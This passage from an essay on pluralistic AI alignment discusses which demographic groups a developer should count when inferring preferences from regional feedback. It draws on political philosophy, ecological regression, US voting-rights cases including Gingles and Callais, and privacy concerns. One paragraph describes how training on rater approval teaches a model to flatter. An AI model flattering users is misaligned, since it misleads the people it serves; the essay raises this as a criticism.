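Some people also have more at stake than others. Wheelchair users may lose more from a bad answer about car-free streets than people who can easily walk, so it seems fair to give their judgments extra weight. The effect of this weight depends on the group estimates. In the running example, where B has twice as many members as A, the regression estimates are 80 percent support for answer 1 in A and 30 percent in B. Answer 1 then has majority support if each member of A counts for more than 1.33 members of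 B. The weight has to exceed 1.67 on the labelled sample's estimates of 65 and 37.5 percent, and 4.33 on the neighbourhood model's estimates of 53 and 43.5 percent. A developer who chose a weight of 1.5 for moral reasons would still not know which answer it favours, because answer 1 would have a majority only on the regression estimates.

Political philosophers have examined past exclusion more closely than any other ground for counting a group. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) answers its title question with a "contingent yes". When groups mistrust each other, or when a group's interests don't yet match familiar political positions, representatives from the group communicate better with its members and bring relevant experience to debates. When a group has been politically subordinate, or its members doubt that the system is legitimate, seeing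 members in office shows that they are able to rule and strengthens their attachment to the system. Mansbridge accepts that such representation can have drawbacks, and thinks they are most worth accepting in these circumstances. *Contingent Yes Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) adds that the effort people put into such representation should vary with the need for it.

A support rate provides little of what Mansbridge has in mind. It records only which of two answers people picked, while members of a group who help write the questions can point out that both answers are insulting. If the group's interests are still unsettled, its members may not have a stable preference to estimate. The argument from past exclusion therefore more strongly supports involving people in a model's development than inferring their preferences from regional feedback.

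A developer who involves people from a group must also decide which members to invite. Dovi (2002), in *Preferable Descriptive Representatives*, objected that the literature explained why disadvantaged groups need representatives of their own but gave no criteria for choosing them. A random sample suits a developer who wants a support rate, but it is less obviously right for a panel of six advisers.

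A group can be excluded without anyone intending it. *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014) describes injustices that arise from well-meaning people's unconscious assumptions, media stereotypes, and the ordinary working of bureaucracies and markets. A feedback pool that leaves out people without internet access could fit this description. According to a summary of Young's work on the website For Work / Against Work, Young argued for group representation in democratic institutions and for policies that differ between groups.

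Two other ways of choosing groups leave the decision to someone other than the developer. One is to let people name the groups they belong to. This respects how they see themselves and can reveal groups that no census records, but without census records the developer is unlikely to know what share of each region's population belongs to those groups.

The other option is to use the groups that the law already protects. These groups differ by country and by the law's purpose. The US Voting Rights Act, for instance, covers race, colour and language minorities but not age or religion. These laws also exist mainly to prevent unfair treatment. A ban on refusing someone a job because of their religion does not imply that a model should answer them as most people of their religion would.

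These grounds often pick out different groups, so a developer has to say why it wants to represent them. Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*, urge designers to explain why pluralism matters in each application. They also distinguish pluralism in how developers build a model from pluralism in the values it expresses. Past exclusion is most directly relevant to how developers build the model, while distinct preferences are most directly relevant to how it answers.

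### Objections to demographic categories

One objection is that categories can harden into fixed identities. If a model learns that older people prefer short answers, it may give them short answers even when they want long ones, and they may come to expect nothing else. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young replies that critics wrongly reduce the politics of group difference to "identity politics". For Young, a group is defined by its members' position in relation to others, and they need not share an identity or opinion. For example, people who use wheelchairs face the same obstacle in stairs, even if their opinions differ.

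This reply works better for deciding whom to consult than for training a model to answer as a group would. Wu and Bodhwani similarly think demographic labels are most defensible for defining a population and checking how well a model serves it, and least defensible as a guide to what a typical member thinks.

Categories can also hide minorities inside a group. Suppose 65 percent of group A prefers answer 1, but support is only 10 percent among recent immigrants, who make up a fifth of the group, and about 79 percent among the other members. A model that always gives A's members the majority answer would give 90 percent of the immigrants an answer they don't prefer, yet the developer could truthfully report that the model follows A's preferences.

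Splitting A into two groups would fix this case, but there is no natural place to stop splitting. The 40 groups defined earlier by sex, age and education become 89 if broader ones such as "women" or "women with degrees" also count. When groups count equally, splitting a group also gives its members more influence, as with the older Belgians in the earlier example. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar weakness in reward models, where adding near-copies of one answer can change how the model scores the others. Counting people instead of groups eliminates the advantage from splitting, but it also removes any extra weight for groups that have more at stake or were excluded in the past.

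### Preferences that a model should not match

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject preference matching as the main goal, whichever groups count. They argue that a model should aim to be competent, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no group's preferences should override. Differences between groups would then affect language, tone, local conventions and the wide range of value trade-offs that respect those limits.

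Their main reason is that people often reward answers they would not want on reflection. Raters tend to prefer agreement to correction, so training on their approval teaches a model to flatter. Many people also hold false beliefs. For example, the typical respondent in rich countries underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated. Kazeev and Phan would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch, but not invent a customer's testimonial or help with bribes, even where bribery is normal.

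This conflicts with Overton pluralism as defined earlier, because judging whether an answer is reasonable by its support could let in a popular falsehood. Kazeev and Phan also discuss a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject preference matching too but want the people affected to negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan fear that people with harmful values would negotiate standards that endorse those values.

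Somebody still has to set the limits, and Kazeev and Phan concede that this is not a purely technical task. They say that how strictly a model enforces honesty is a compromise with what users will tolerate. They add that some governments require models to assert particular claims, and that a developer must then obey or leave the market.

For a developer with regional feedback, their argument is most useful for sorting questions by whether group preferences matter. If 60 percent of a region prefers an answer with a false claim about vaccines, the developer does not need to work out which group liked it. Group preferences do matter when the question is whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Sorting questions this way also avoids excluding people, since someone who is wrong about vaccines still counts on the question about streets.

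### How geography decides who is heard

Regional data also limit which groups can be counted, because regression can estimate a group's preferences only if the group's share varies between regions. Suppose two groups each make up 20 percent of the people giving feedback across 100 regions, and choice shares typically lie 5 points from the regression line. The standard deviation of the group's share across regions is 20 points for the first group and 2 points for the second. By the formula given earlier, the standard error of the estimated gap between each group and everyone else is about 2.5 points for the first and 25 points for the second. Estimating the second group's gap as precisely as the first's would take 10,000 regions.

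None of the grounds for counting a group justifies treating the two groups differently. They have the same number of members, and those members could have the same stake in the answers, the same legal protection and equally distinctive views.

Past exclusion comes closest to an exception, because housing discrimination helped concentrate some groups in particular places. Regional data can therefore be informative about Black residents of segregated American cities. But this overlap is a coincidence, since women and disabled people have also faced exclusion and live almost everywhere. Regional data reveal very little about them.

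Geography has a comparable effect in elections. Cannon and Rosenman studied Los Angeles, where 12 percent of residents are Asian and 8 percent are Black. Black voters are concentrated in the south of the city, while Asian voters are spread out and make up at most 19 percent of registered voters in any council district. Among people who voted in the contests that decided the 2022 and 2024 council seats, an estimated 70 percent of Black voters supported the winner in their district, compared with 52 percent of Asian voters. In the 2022 mayoral race, about 73 percent of Black voters and 56 percent of Asian voters chose the candidate who came first in their council district.

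### Ways to include groups that live everywhere

The developer might merge an evenly spread group with another one so that the combined share varies more between regions, but the estimate then mostly reflects the group whose share varies. Suppose group C averages 20 percent of the people but is concentrated in some regions, while group D is 10 percent of every region. Answer 1 is supported by 80 percent of C, 20 percent of D and 50 percent of everyone else. True support in the merged group is 60 percent, but regression estimates 74 percent because all the differences between regions come from C. A developer who applied this estimate to D would wrongly conclude that most of its members support Answer 1.

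Reporting the group's preference as unknown is more honest, and it discourages readers from assuming that the overall average applies. But the developer still has to train the model. If a group's support could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, minimax regret gives its members each answer half the time, with a largest possible loss of 50 points. In the running example, the largest possible loss for B was 15 points. Members of a group labelled "unknown" therefore still risk a larger loss because of where they live.

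Labelled feedback is the only remedy whose accuracy doesn't depend on where a group's members live. A random sample of 100 members gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Finding those members costs more when the group is evenly spread. If it makes up 5 percent of every region, a developer must screen about 2,000 people to find 100 members. Labels are still worth most for these groups, so a developer who already has regional totals should spend most of the labelling budget on them and keep a smaller sample to check the regression estimates for concentrated groups.

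A more radical reply is to represent views instead of demographic groups. The proportional method described earlier does this using only overall percentages. Cannon and Rosenman's election simulations support a similar approach. Adding more single-member districts did little for under-represented communities in Los Angeles, while larger districts that elect several members by proportional ranked voting helped more. In those districts, voters who live far apart can combine to elect someone.

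Ali and colleagues also found that keeping disagreement in the training data can reduce toxicity even without group labels. Training on every rating reduced toxicity more than training on majority ratings did. Part of the advantage could come from having more training data, but averaging the ratings for each answer worked almost as well (a 22.9-point reduction) even though it leaves only one rating per answer. The average preserves some information about how strongly people objected, which a majority vote discards. These toxicity results don't show whether people with minority views got answers they liked.

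A serious drawback of representing views is that nobody can see who holds them. If a model serves 20 percent of users badly, it matters whether they are a random fifth of the population or mostly disabled people, and nobody can tell which from records of views alone. A reasonable compromise is to train on the full range of views and also collect feedback, labelled by group, from the groups with the strongest claims based on stake or past exclusion, so that the developer can check how well the model serves them.

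### Voting-rights law as a precedent

American courts have used ecological inference to decide when a group is entitled to representation. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), Black voters in North Carolina challenged state legislative districts that each elected several members, arguing that white majorities regularly outvoted them. The U.S. Supreme Court set three conditions for such claims under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act.

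| What the minority must show | Why the Court required it | Counterpart in feedback on AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is large and compact enough to form a majority in a district with one member | Otherwise the existing district isn't what prevents it from winning | None, because a model need not give everyone in a region the same answer |
| Its members tend to vote alike | Otherwise it has no distinct interests for the district to thwart | Most members prefer the same answers |
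| The white majority votes as a bloc and usually defeats its candidates | Otherwise its voters can still elect the people they prefer | Pooled training usually favours answers that the group rejects |

The evidence on voting came mainly from the political scientist Bernard Grofman, who analysed 53 elections. He used regression on precinct totals and also looked at precincts where nearly everyone was of the same race. In all but two elections, Black voters alone would have produced a different result from white voters alone. This test depends on which candidate each group preferred, not on the exact size of the gap, so it is less affected by regression's tendency to exaggerate differences, provided that the groups did prefer different candidates.

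The Court's reason for the compactness condition doesn't apply to AI developers, so the condition doesn't justify ignoring groups that live everywhere. The Court observed that if a minority is spread evenly, no way of drawing single-member districts would let it elect its own candidates, so the existing boundaries can't be blamed for its defeats. A developer, however, can adapt answers to people who live far apart.

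In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) narrowed the test sharply. After a federal judge found that Louisiana's map probably violated Section 2, the state had drawn a second majority-Black district among its six. The Court ruled by six votes to three that Section 2 had not required this district, which made the new map an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. The three conditions from *Gingles* survive, with new requirements:

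- Challengers must show that the extra district is possible using maps drawn without regard to race. Those maps must also meet all of the state's lawful aims, including partisan advantage.
- Their evidence of bloc voting must control for party, so that party affiliation cannot explain the difference between racial groups.
- Their other evidence must focus on intentional discrimination in the present.

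According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), challengers must present evidence that supports a strong inference of discriminatory intent, though they don't have to prove it outright. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that meeting this standard would be nearly impossible, since a state could defend its map by announcing a partisan aim. The essay *Bang, Bang, Bang*, published by Stanford Law School, objects that Congress amended Section 2 in 1982 to cover discriminatory results as well as intent.

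Lower courts are already applying the decision. *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters' redistricting win in Georgia* (Rice, 2026) reports that an appeals court sent back a case that Black voters had won in 2023.

Developers, like courts, face the question of whether a difference between racial groups counts when party explains it. Suppose 90 percent of Black users and 40 percent of White users are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans. If 80 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans prefer answer 1, whatever their race, then support is 74 percent among Black users and 44 percent among White users. This 30-point gap would be evidence of racially polarised preferences under *Gingles* as courts used to apply it, but not under *Callais*, because party explains all of it.

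The right approach depends on why a developer counts the group. A developer who wants to match distinct preferences only needs to represent Democrats and Republicans, because race adds no information once party is known. For a developer who wants to avoid repeating past exclusion, the cause of the gap between Black and White users matters less. A model that always gave answer 2 would fail 74 percent of Black users and 44 percent of White users, and Black users would still receive worse service even if party explained the difference.

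Controlling for party also makes the estimation harder. The analyst needs joint counts of race and party in each precinct, and some of the resulting groups, such as Black Republicans in North Carolina, are tiny.

Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring in *Callais*, objected that earlier decisions had given racial groups "an entitlement to roughly proportional representation". Distributional pluralism aimed at demographic groups could face the same objection. But *Callais* concerns what governments may do when they draw districts, not whose preferences a company should learn.

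Compact districts do not always favour the group they contain. *Black voters in Louisiana sue to elect judges parish-wide* (Arrington, 2026) describes a recent lawsuit in which Black voters in Caddo Parish are using *Callais* to challenge single-member judicial districts. They argue that these districts dilute their votes and that they can elect the judges they prefer in parish-wide elections. In both elections and regional feedback, whether a boundary helps a group depends on how many of its members are on each side.

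### Inferring groups that people never disclosed

Ali and colleagues asked participants for their gender, age, ethnicity and politics, and told them that their ratings would help train future models. People whose judgments reach a developer as regional totals may never have had the same chance to agree or refuse.

Cannon and Rosenman's study shows how much researchers can infer about people without asking them. California's voter file doesn't record race, so they applied a version of the surname method to every registered voter. They then estimated the probability that each voter had supported the winning candidate. They wanted to find out which communities the city's electoral system leaves under-represented, and they shared the results with the commission considering reforms. Without these estimates, the city would have had much weaker evidence that Asian voters are often outvoted.

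Estimating a rate for a group reveals less about individuals than assigning a group to each person. If a developer combines census figures with regional totals and concludes that 65 percent of A prefers answer 1, the developer has not labelled anyone as a member of A and has learned little about any individual. Surname methods do label individuals, though only with a probability. If such a method gives each of many people a 75 percent chance of belonging to A, about a quarter of them belong to another group, and some of those who do belong to A may have had good reason not to disclose it.

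Group rates can still compromise privacy, however. Suppose a region has 10 members of A and 90 of B, and 95 of the 100 people chose answer 2. At least half of A's members there must have chosen it. If all 100 people did, the total reveals everyone's choice. Such cases are more common in smaller regions, so the finer breakdowns that give developers narrower bounds also reduce privacy. A data provider could lower the risk by setting a minimum region size and withholding totals that are nearly unanimous.

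A rate can also harm a group without exposing any individual member. For example, a government might want to know whether a religious minority prefers answers critical of the state. Individual consent offers little protection, because data from a few hundred willing members is enough to estimate the preferences of everyone else in the group. This is a reason to consult members of the group before publishing the rate, and sometimes a reason not to calculate it.

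Refusing to infer anything also harms people, because a developer who knows nothing about a group can't discover that the model serves it badly. The case for inference is therefore strongest when the purpose is to check how a model treats groups. This check requires only rates for whole groups, and the developer can delete any individual labels afterwards.

Steering answers by group is harder to defend because the model must infer a person's group from their name, location or writing style if they haven't stated it. Someone who chose not to mention their religion would get answers based on what others of that religion are thought to prefer. A developer can avoid this inference by letting users choose the perspective they want, whether or not it belongs to a demographic group.
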